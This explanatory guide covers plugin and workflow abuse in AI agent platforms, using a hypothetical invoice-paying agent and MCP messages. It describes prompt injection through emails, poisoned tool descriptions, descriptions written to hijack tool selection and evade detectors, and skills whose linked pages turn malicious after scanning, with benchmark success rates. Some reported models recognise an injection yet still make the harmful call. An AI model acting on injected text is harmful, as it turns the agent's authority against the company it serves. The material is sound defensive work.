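# Preventing plugin abuse and unauthorised workflow calls in AI agent platforms

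## How an agent platform loads plugins and runs workflows

An AI agent platform is software that runs a language model in a loop and lets it act on other systems. A language model by itself only produces text. The platform gives it a list of operations, checks its output for a request to use one, carries out the request, and adds the result to the model's context (the text it works from). The model then produces another request or its answer. Businesses use these platforms to answer customers, update records, write software and pay bills, so a mistaken or malicious request can do damage well outside the conversation.

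A tool is one operation the model can request, such as finding an invoice. The platform gives the model each tool's name, a text description and a list of arguments. A plugin is an installable module that adds tools, instructions or code to the platform; vendors also call plugins extensions, connectors, skills or tool servers. A workflow is a stored sequence of steps that its author sets in advance and the platform runs when a user, an agent, a schedule or an outside request starts it. The model, by contrast, chooses its tool calls as it goes. An agent usually starts a workflow through a tool, but a schedule can start the same workflow without the model, so a check that runs only in the model's loop will miss it.

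OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in 2023, and the field then moved to function calling. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes this as the model producing a structured call and the application executing it. Developers still had to connect each application to each service separately. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to end that duplication, according to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026). MCP is an open standard that lets agents list and call tools offered by separate servers. The project's July release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, though this is a loose measure because automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

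### Skills and tool servers

A tool server is a program that runs separately from the model and answers requests in MCP's message format. A skill is mostly text. The documentation of Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic developed and then made open, describes a skill as a folder with one required file that contains a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions into context and follows them, running the scripts if the task calls for it.

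Tool servers and skills give a platform different things to inspect. A request to a tool server is a message that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary code can read that message and refuse it. A skill's instructions go straight into the model's context, and no message marks when the model starts to act on them, so the platform can inspect only the tool calls that follow. A skill's script runs wherever the agent runs code and can reach any files and credentials there.

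### The accounts agent

A company's accounts department might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads the messages suppliers send to a shared mailbox, compares each invoice with the company's records and starts a payment workflow. The workflow takes a supplier, an invoice number and an amount, matches them to a purchase order, pays the bank account in the supplier's record and records the payment in the ledger.

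The caller is the person, agent or program on whose authority the platform makes a call. Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. This agent has three callers: a clerk who types requests, a nightly schedule that works through new invoices, and the company's purchasing system, which sends a web request when goods arrive. When the agent starts the payment workflow, it acts on behalf of one of them. A supplier who writes to the mailbox is not a caller, because nobody has given the supplier authority to start anything, even though the supplier's words reach the model.

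| Tool | What it does | Credential behind it | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mailbox` | Reads the shared mailbox | Mailbox account, read access | Brings an attacker's text to the model; exposes suppliers' letters |
| `send_email` | Sends from the shared address | Mailbox account, send access | Sends company records to an outsider, or a fraudulent request in the company's name |
| `lookup_invoice` | Finds an invoice by number; comes from a plugin in a public marketplace | Key to the invoice archive, read access | The plugin's publisher copies the archive or returns false amounts |
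| `get_supplier` | Reads a supplier's record | Accounting-system service account, read access | Reveals suppliers' bank details |
| `update_supplier` | Changes a supplier's record, bank account included | Accounting-system service account, write access | Diverts every later payment to that supplier |
| `start_payment` | Starts the supplier-payment workflow | Workflow account that can release bank payments | Pays the company's money to an attacker |

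None of these credentials belongs to the clerk. A clerk with no right to change bank details in the accounting system could ask the agent to change them, and the system would identify the requester only as a service account with write access. The tools are also more harmful together than the rows suggest. Reading supplier records does limited harm until the agent can also send email, and changing a supplier's bank account loses no money until the next payment goes out.

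### The path of a call

Suppose the clerk asks what the company owes on invoice 4471. The platform's owner can place a control at any of the four steps that lead to the answer: installation, listing, calling and execution.

An administrator installs the invoice-lookup plugin well before anyone asks the question, by choosing it in the marketplace, telling the platform where its server is, and supplying the key to the invoice archive. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Architecture overview* calls the platform the host, which creates one client, a connecting component, for each server. The server may run on the platform's own machine or on the plugin publisher's. Under the base specification, MCP's *Overview* (2026), a local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment in which it runs, while a remote one should follow MCP's authorisation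 framework. "Should" is weaker than "must" in such documents, so a remote server may have no authentication at all. The administrator can intervene by rejecting the plugin, pinning it to a version someone has reviewed, or giving it a narrower key.

To list the available tools, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The platform merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and presents it to the model. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the open internet, reports that an agent reads tool descriptions as trusted context before it writes any arguments. The publisher of `lookup_invoice` can therefore get text to the model before anyone uses the tool, which attackers exploit in tool poisoning. According to the Model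 Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, a server's tools may also change over time, and only clients that have subscribed to change notices receive them. The list may therefore stop matching the one the administrator first saw. A platform can respond by showing the model fewer tools, or by withholding any description that differs from the reviewed version.

The model now proposes a call to `lookup_invoice` with the number 4471. The model has no connection to the server, so the platform's code has to read the proposal and send it on. Before sending it, the platform can run a policy check (a decision by ordinary code, outside the model) that allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require this check, so an application can follow the message format and still have no control at this point. The specification recommends that a person always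 be able to deny a call, but it leaves the means to the application. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) shows that NextChat, an open-source chat application, sends the model's request directly to the tool without asking anyone to approve it, and only logs the call.

The server executes the call. Its code opens the invoice archive with the key from installation, and the archive receives only that key, with nothing to identify the clerk or the model. The same Model Context Protocol page requires servers to validate their inputs, enforce access controls, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. Whoever wrote the server is responsible for doing this. For a plugin from a public marketplace, that person is a stranger, and the platform's owner does better to rely on limits the stranger cannot change: which files the code can open, which network addresses it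 can reach, and what the key permits.

The client then adds the server's answer to the model's context, and the loop repeats. That answer is also outside text, and the model may act on what it contains. The specification advises clients to pass tool errors to the model as well, so that it can correct its arguments and retry, which is useful when a date is in the wrong format. But if the platform reports a refusal as an ordinary error, the model may try again with different arguments.

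A call to `start_payment` follows the same path up to execution. The workflow then runs its stored steps under its own account without calling the model again, so any later check on the payment has to be one of those steps.

### The message itself

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a plain-text format in which one program asks another to run a named method. For remote servers, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page lays down how a request must look under the version of 28 July 2026. The clerk's question produces this one:

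```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: lookup_invoice

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "lookup_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_number": "4471" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
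      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "AccountsAgent",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are HTTP headers, and the rest is the body. In the body, `id` lets the client match the reply to the request, `method` gives the kind of request, `name` identifies the tool, and `arguments` contains the values the model wrote. The `_meta` block must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which are the optional features the client supports (none here). If the server requires an access token, the client sends this credential, which defines what the caller may do, in another header.

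Three of the headers repeat values from the body so that a gateway, a program between the platform and the servers, can route or refuse a call without reading the body. If the headers and body could differ, a request could get past the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the headers and a different tool in the body. A server that processes the body must therefore reject any request in which the repeated values don't match. A gateway that checks only the headers relies on the server to make that comparison.

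The `clientInfo` field does not prove who a client is. Clients fill it in themselves, nothing in the protocol verifies it, and the Model Context Protocol specification warns against basing security decisions on it. The July version also removed the opening handshake and the session that earlier versions kept between client and server. Each request must now carry everything the server needs to process it, and the server cannot assume that consecutive requests come from the same sender.

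The message has no field recording where the number 4471 came from. It would be the same whether the clerk typed the number or the model copied it from a supplier's email. Unless the platform tracked the source earlier, the server has no way to separate what the caller asked for from text written by someone else.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system to do this. For the accounts agent, the equivalent is an email that contains both an invoice and a request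 addressed to the agent.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately so that the database never mistakes one for the other. David C argues that there may never be such a fix for language models, because they receive a single run of text and predict what comes next. Training and carefully marking outside text make attacks less likely to succeed, but some still can. The article advises planning for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct control of the agent's tools. For the accounts agent, that means assuming an email could cause anything listed in the last column of the table.

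The article classes prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, an older type of fault in which a program with legitimate authority is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

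The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to pass it a capability for that file, which the user did not have. Hardy did not think a list of forbidden file names would help, since someone would have to extend it whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

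The accounts agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it acts on an email using the workflow account's power to pay. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the accounts agent from doing its job, which is to start payments in response to suppliers' emails, because a supplier has no right to start a payment. A company that still wants the agent has to let it use some facts from the email, such as an invoice number, but the agent's authority to pay has to come from somewhere else.

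### Least privilege and checking every access

Two long-established rules of computer security limit what a confused deputy can do. The first, least privilege, means giving each program and user only the access its task requires. If staff change suppliers' bank details by hand a few times a month, the accounts agent may not need `update_supplier`. Without that tool, someone who steers the agent by email could still make it pay a real supplier too early or too much, but could not use it to send the money to a new account.

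The other rule is that every access must be checked, each time and by every route. Checking each time means that a revoked permission fails at the next call. On an agent platform, the unchecked route is often a tool that the platform has merely hidden. Leaving `start_payment` out of the list shown to the model makes a call less likely, but the tool is still open if the workflow accepts any request that names it. The clerk's conversation, the nightly schedule and the purchasing system all lead to the same payment workflow, and a single check can cover all three only at the workflow's own entry.

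## How plugins and workflows are abused

### Listing the ways in

An owner should list the ways into a platform before choosing controls, because each control covers only some of them. A filter on incoming email, for example, does not check a plugin's description. For each tool, the owner records who wrote its code, who can change its description and who can write the content it returns. For each workflow, the owner records who can send the request that starts it, and for each agent, which other agents can give it work. The owner then notes beside each entry the worst call that could follow, considering every tool the agent has, not only the one the text came through.

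Some entries for the accounts agent are easy to miss. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can send text that `read_mailbox` will return. `get_supplier` reads the company's own accounting system, but suppliers may have typed parts of those records. The publisher of `lookup_invoice` controls its code, description and output.

Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published a list of this kind for a mock investment assistant, giving the threats and mitigations for each of nine attacks. The researchers built the assistant on two agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and ran the same attacks on both. They traced most of the weaknesses to insecure design, wrong settings and unsafe tools, and found little that depended on the framework. In one attack, a user obtained another user's data by changing a record reference, because the tool did not check who owned the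 record.

Which checks can help depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who controls a plugin's code, such as the publisher of a malicious marketplace plugin, doesn't need to influence the model because the code already runs with the key the administrator supplied. Someone who can send the request that starts a workflow can also bypass the model if the workflow doesn't authenticate its callers. An attacker may also work through another agent. The Hacker News reported findings by the security firm AppOmni that default settings in ServiceNow's Now Assist let planted text lead one agent to recruit a more powerful one. Attacks through a tool's description or returned content use text to influence the model and turn the agent into a confused deputy, so ordinary access control does little against them.

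### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description, which the model reads before it plans. The format does not separate documentation from instructions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that a server can also put injected instructions in the tool's responses and in argument descriptions, which the model reads as it fills in the arguments.

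The researchers examined the code of eleven frameworks, along with direct use of OpenAI's programming interface, and found no check on description text in any of them. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP developer kit said that the host should provide protection by reviewing tool calls. LangChain's maintainers said their library was supposed to pass the text on unchanged, and Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. An owner who installs a stranger's plugin therefore has to arrange for the description text to be checked.

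A poisoned tool can cause harm without running, because all plugins share one context and a sentence in one plugin's description can change how the model uses another plugin's tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a malicious server with no access to email could redirect an agent's use of a trusted email server. In the accounts agent, the description of `lookup_invoice` could lead the model to write a different account number into a call to `update_supplier`. The attack would not use the plugin's key, which can only read the invoice archive, and nothing unusual would appear in a log of the plugin's own calls. The agent lacks a check that compares the account number with a source the plugin's publisher cannot influence.

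### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large benchmark for tool poisoning, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each of its 1,348 cases, the model received a server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary user request. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model proposed a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the attacker's instruction. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack, although the poisoned tool's text had clearly affected the model. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures.

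The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) averaged 36.5% over 20 model settings and reached 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the attacker's text. Explicit refusals were rare, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. The most successful attacks, at 46.7%, changed an argument in a call the user had asked for. Attacks that tried to make the model call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's stated function and 26.7% when it did not. Greater capability didn't protect the models. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.5%.

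Every model in that benchmark dates from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace tested 18 models. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model in all twelve set-ups, for 9,720 combinations, and executed the models' proposed calls rather than only reading them. To detect whether data had left, they planted a secret and logged incoming requests on a server. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The secret verifiably reached the logging server in 12.1% of the successful attacks. That share would probably have been higher, but many of the test's malicious tools were built to record a call without sending anything.

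Some current models do much better. Attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 1.9%, compared with 14.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 12.4%. But newer models aren't always safer. The rate for Mistral Large 3 was 43.7%, twice that of Mistral Large 2, and Amazon Nova Pro had the highest rate at 49.7%. The choice of framework mattered far less, with nine of the twelve set-ups between 23.4% and 26.1%. Recognising an attack is not always enough to stop it. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

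Rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the 2026 test, which used different scenarios and a different definition of success. The improvement among Claude models is more convincing because both generations were given the same test. But the scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in the newer models' training data, and a real attacker can adapt. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) optimised tool descriptions against an agent. On MCPTox tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, 62.7% of their attempts changed the targeted argument and evaded five detectors. They tested no Claude model, so it is unknown whether the rates below 2% would stay that low under such an attack.

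Reading descriptions one at a time may miss some attacks. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) cites one, ShareLock, that spreads its text over several descriptions.

### Descriptions written to win the model's choice

An attacker can also publish a tool that competes with a legitimate one and write its description so that the model is more likely to choose it. The description doesn't have to instruct the model to leak data, because once the model calls the tool, the attacker's code receives the arguments and can return any output.

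A platform with many tools usually chooses which one to call in two steps. A retriever converts the user's request and each tool's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the few descriptions closest to the request. The model then reads this shortlist and picks one tool. A malicious tool has to be selected at both steps before the platform will call it.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, a method for writing a malicious tool's description so that an agent chooses that tool. The attacker is assumed to have no view of the target's tools, retriever or model, and prepares the description on a stand-in system. The tests covered eight models and two collections of tools, with 700 requests for each collection. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.43% of the time in MetaTool and 85.14%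 in the larger ToolBench. Claude 3 Haiku, the least susceptible model, still chose it at least 70% of the time. A single malicious tool among ToolBench's 9,650 legitimate ones reached the retriever's five-tool shortlist for at least 95% of requests. In a smaller test, a description written only for the retriever reached the shortlist every time, but GPT-4o chose the tool in just 5% of trials.

These models are old, but the newest evidence shows little improvement. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) repeated ToolHijacker against GPT-5 with ten tools to choose from and measured success rates of 80.85% and 88.65% on two collections. Their own method reached 92.13%, and none of the five detectors they tried flagged more than 4.25% of its descriptions. People who ranked descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious) gave them an average rank of 4.00, compared with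 4.03 for a genuine description. Such a description can read like ordinary advertising, so a model trained to refuse suspicious orders has nothing to refuse.

The missing control is the owner's decision about which tool does which job. If the accounts agent has only one approved tool for finding invoices, a rival tool's description can't get it chosen. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes the reverse attack, which targets the retriever to keep valid tools off the shortlist. This could prevent a safety check if one of those tools performed it. A check that must always happen therefore belongs in the platform's code or the workflow, where it doesn't depend on the model choosing it.

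### Returned content and permitted tools

Content that a tool returns enters the model's context in the middle of a task, as the newest text, and this affects which attacks work. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts written for returned content into tool descriptions, the attacks' success rate on Qwen3-8B fell to 0.1% or less. They suggest that an instruction stands out when it has just arrived but is harder to notice among dozens of descriptions already in the context. A platform that has passed a test of one of these routes may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks through the other.

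Harmful calls often use a tool for what it was built to do. In Unit 42's investment assistant, a tool for reading news pages could open any address, so an attacker used it to reach a private server inside the company's network. Filtering the attacker's text might have helped, but limiting the addresses the tool could open would have stopped the attack regardless of its wording.

`start_payment` raises the same problem when an email leads the agent to pay too early or too much. A policy check that verifies only that the agent may start payments will allow the call. The check must also compare the amount with the purchase order and confirm that the goods have arrived.

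Tool output can also cause harm without containing an instruction. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* mentions Potemkin, an attack that uses tool output to mislead the agent about its environment. If `lookup_invoice` returned a false amount, the accounts agent could follow its instructions correctly and still propose the wrong payment, and a filter that checks for commands would not detect the false amount.

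### When harmless calls add up

A check on a single call can examine the tool, the arguments and perhaps the caller, but the harm may depend on what the agent did earlier. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) analyses a case reported by the security firm Snyk. An agent had one server for fetching web pages and another for converting files to text. The user asked for a summary of a page, and hidden text on the page led the agent to read a local file and send its contents to the attacker. Four controls were missing. Nothing kept the page's text from steering later calls, and nothing restricted the use of both servers in one task. The user's consent to a summary was also treated as consent to open files and send data, and the log showed a series of calls that each looked valid.

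Reviewing each plugin's code would not have revealed this path. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) explains that the links between tools are not in the source code, because the model or the user makes them at run time. An attacker isn't always necessary, either. *MCPHunt* (2026) studies how credentials move between systems when an agent faithfully carries out an ordinary task that reads from one and writes to another.

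In one particularly costly sequence, the accounts agent calls `update_supplier` with an attacker's account number and then calls the payment workflow. The workflow might check that the money is going to the account in the supplier's record, but that record now contains the attacker's number, so both calls pass their checks and the money goes to the attacker. To catch this, the workflow also needs to check when the account number last changed and who confirmed it.

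Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, measured how readily models complete such sequences. In one example, the model compresses a document, deletes the original as a duplicate and then clears out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy. Over 483 cases, with up to three attempts at the last step, the attack success rate averaged 91.2% across eight models, including GPT-4.1. The figure is for attacks by the user, not by an outsider planting text, and the researchers gave each model an invented history in which it had already taken every step but the last. On 32 tasks with real MCP tools, where the attacker had less information, GPT-4.1 completed 35.5% of the attacks. The study did not test any 2026 models.

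Asking the model to be careful helped only briefly. A prompt that told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits before each call cut the attack success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt the rate was back up to 86.7%. A rule in ordinary code doesn't weaken with repeated attempts. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, gives the example of a rule that stops data read by a file tool from reaching a tool that sends it over the network, unless someone explicitly approves.

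### OWASP's categories and the accounts agent

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its ten categories, listed in Giskard (2025), give auditors and vendors a shared vocabulary. Some categories describe causes and others describe consequences, so one attack often fits several.

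Using text to turn an agent towards an attacker's purpose is Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), whether the text comes from an email or a tool description. If the agent then misuses a legitimate tool, the attack is also Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), and harmful sequences of tool calls fit there too. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes compromised tools under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), so poisoned tool descriptions and rival tools also belong there. A workflow call made without authority, or with someone else's, fits Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03). Malicious plugin code can lead to Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05), and a deceptive request from another agent falls under Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07).

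Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) applies if the accounts agent saves an attacker's text and rereads it in a later session. Cascading Failures (ASI08) applies if a false invoice amount spreads into the ledger and then into other workflows. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) applies when a clerk approves a bad payment because the agent recommended it. Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers agents that themselves act outside their purpose, which none of the attacks below requires.

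| What the attacker controls | Path | Harm | Check that would stop it | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of the invoice-lookup plugin | A new version copies every invoice its key can read | The invoice archive leaks | Run the plugin on the company's own machine, pin the reviewed version and block all network addresses except the archive's | ASI04, ASI05 |
| Description of `lookup_invoice` | The text changes the account number in a call to `update_supplier` | Later payments go to the attacker | Accept a new account number only after staff confirm it with the supplier through a known contact | ASI01, ASI02, ASI04 |
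| Description of a rival invoice tool | The model picks the rival, which returns a false amount | The company pays too much | Allow one approved tool for invoice lookups and refuse calls to any other | ASI02, ASI04 |
| A supplier's email | The text leads the agent to call `start_payment` early or for too much | The company pays money it does not owe | In the workflow, compare the amount with the purchase order and the record of goods received | ASI01, ASI02 |
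| A supplier's email | The agent calls `get_supplier`, then `send_email` | Other suppliers' bank details leave the company | Block outgoing email that contains data from supplier records unless a person approves it | ASI01, ASI02 |
| A supplier's email | The agent calls `update_supplier`, then `start_payment` | The payment goes to the attacker's account | Hold any payment to a changed account until staff confirm the change | ASI01, ASI02 |
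| The request that starts the payment workflow | An outsider sends the request straight to the workflow's web address | The company makes a payment nobody authorised | Authenticate every caller at the workflow's entry and check what that caller may start | ASI03 |
| Another agent in the company | A helpdesk agent that has read planted text asks the accounts agent for supplier records | Bank details reach someone with no right to see them | Check the rights of the person who made the original request | ASI03, ASI07 |

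## Vetting a plugin and keeping it as reviewed

A reviewer who approves a plugin has seen its files as they stood on one day. The agent may run different files a month later, after an update or a change of owner. The owner therefore has to decide whether to trust the plugin, and then make sure the agent keeps running what the reviewer saw. In order, the steps are:

1. Decide who may add plugins, and list those already installed.
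2. Find out who publishes the plugin.
3. Read its instructions as well as its code.
4. Compare the access it requests with its stated purpose.
5. Scan it for known attacks.
6. Pin the reviewed version.
7. Verify that the installed files are the pinned ones.
8. Review it again whenever anything changes.

During 2026, attackers or researchers found a way past almost every step in vetting a plugin and keeping it as reviewed. Much of the evidence comes from firms that sell scanners, monitoring or private marketplaces. Outsiders can rarely check these firms' counts of victims, but they have examined some of the plugins and software fixes.

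### Deciding who may add plugins

A plugin usually runs with all the permissions of the account that runs the agent. Red Hat (2026), in guidance on plugins for the coding agent Claude Code, describes how one install can lead to a skill invoking a command, which calls a script, which contacts a tool server. The user agreed only to the install. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published a common packaging format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026. It puts skills and tool-server settings in a single directory, so a reviewer has to list everything in the package before judging any of it.

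Users may request plugins, but only administrators should be able to install them or add the marketplaces they come from. Once an administrator adds a marketplace, its operator influences which plugins people can install and, where updates are automatic, what later updates contain.

Many companies will also have plugins that predate any rule. The Hacker News (2026) advises finding these first, since people installed most of them without a review. The search should cover individual computers as well as the central platform, because a skill is only a folder that anyone can copy.

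### Checking the publisher

People often judge a plugin by its popularity. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment showing how easily a publisher can make a new plugin look popular. AIR built a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to make a web page with Google's design tool Stitch, and submitted it to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. Stars are bookmarks that readers often take as recommendations. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, which gave it the repository's star count. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

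Download counts are also unreliable when attackers copy a legitimate skill. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned existing skills and later added credential-stealing code to the clones. The security firm Zenity counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of clones. A clone that works as well as the original can build up a good record before the malicious code is added, so that record is weak evidence that its next version is safe.

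A better check is to look outside the marketplace. For the invoice-lookup plugin, the administrator can check whether the website of the company that makes the archive software links to it. The administrator should also look at what else the publisher has listed. Unit 42 describes one publisher on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, that put the same malicious payload into most of its skills. But an honest publisher can lose control of its account, so the remaining steps apply to known publishers too.

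### Reading the instructions as well as the code

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and confirmed malicious payloads in the text instructions of 76. A reviewer who read only the scripts would have missed them. An owner also can't rely on the model to refuse malicious instructions in place of a review. Daniel Vaughan cites tests by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 adversarial skill files, in which the attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code. Those rates may not hold for other agents.

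A careful reader can still miss an attack. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines AIR's skill file and finds no malicious line in it. The file instructs the agent to treat an online documentation page as authoritative, install what the page calls for, and not bother the user with the details. Hoppe points out that an honest author could write the same instructions for a new software kit. The only thing wrong was the page's address, which contained Stitch's name but belonged to AIR.

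The review should have checked who owns each address in the instructions. Reviewers should also question any skill that lets the agent install software based on text outside the package. For a tool server, they must also read the tool and argument descriptions.

### Comparing access with purpose

Suppose the invoice-lookup plugin's listing asks for five kinds of access. The administrator can take them one at a time:

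| Requested access | Does finding an invoice need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices in the archive | Yes | Grant, for supplier invoices only |
| Change or delete invoices | No | Refuse, and issue a read-only key |
| Connect to the archive's address | Yes | Grant |
| Connect to the publisher's address for usage statistics | No | Refuse, because the same connection could carry invoices |
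| Update itself | No | Turn this off, and let administrators install new versions |

If the plugin won't run without the access the administrator has refused, the company should look for another one.

This comparison can expose plugins that contain nothing an antivirus program would recognise. Unit 42 examined a ClawHub skill called `money-radar`, which compared brokers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. The skill required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside site before answering any financial question. Links in the list earned commission for the skill's developer. Another skill, `letssendit`, led agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could profit from a token launch.

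Unit 42 recommends comparing the connections a skill makes after installation with those mentioned in its documentation. A listing is only the publisher's statement. The refusals in the table have little effect until the platform confines the plugin's code.

### What scanners catch

A scanner checks a plugin's files for known malicious patterns, sometimes using a language model. ClawHub had no such screening when attackers began uploading malicious skills. In early February 2026, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. Bitdefender found roughly 17% of the skills it analysed to be malicious, while Snyk confirmed 76 cases, or just under 2%.

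Different samples and definitions probably explain much of the gap. Snyk counted only payloads that a person had helped confirm, and it counted the same skill again if someone republished it under a new name. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study from OpenClaw, cautions that any such percentage depends on the detector being reliable.

ClawHub then added two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and blocked the skills they flagged. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that users could download. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered programs that steal data from Macs. Both used a fake setup requirement, as did more than 300 of the skills Koi had already described. Even so, one had a "Pass" verdict and the other had no verdict.

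Another of the five hid its payload in a file too large for many scanners to process. The software company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. The remaining two were `money-radar` and `letssendit`. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. The five prove that the scanners missed some attacks, but Unit 42 gives no total from which to calculate a miss rate.

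Researchers have found scanners easy to evade. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes four test skills that got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, another public skill directory. Three of the four took less than an hour to devise and build. An attacker can test a skill against any public scanner and adjust it until it passes. According to VentureBeat, the three major scanners for Anthropic's skills also fail to inspect bundled test files as a place from which code can run.

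Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can catch lazy copies of known attacks. The owner should stop an installation if the scan flags the plugin, but should never approve a plugin just because it passed. Someone also has to read the flagged plugins and decide, because in Snyk's data 534 skills had at least one critical issue, seven times the number with a confirmed malicious payload.

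### Text that changes after the scan

Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those on skills.sh, cleared the skill `brand-landingpage` when its documentation link led to Google's genuine Stitch pages. After people had installed the skill, the firm AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which let the firm count the agents it had reached; it reported about 26,000.

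AIR is the only source for that number, and The Hacker News notes that the firm was launching its own skill marketplace. The method is easier to confirm, because Hoppe could still read the skill file in the public repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published the experiment.

No improvement to the scanner would fully solve this problem. A scan examines the package's files at one moment, but the agent's later behaviour also depends on anything it fetches while it works, so a package can become harmful without any change to its files. Even a scanner that followed every link would retrieve only what the page's owner chose to serve that day.

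The page may also change owners without the skill's author knowing. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a finding by the firm Manifold Security that web addresses skill authors had used as placeholders later redirected visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors saw them, so a scanner might miss them.

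The safest remedy is to copy any outside instructions into the package, review the copy and remove the link. If a plugin has to fetch live data, such as exchange rates, the platform should treat the result as untrusted text. The platform should never install software because a fetched page contains instructions to do so.

### Pinning the reviewed version

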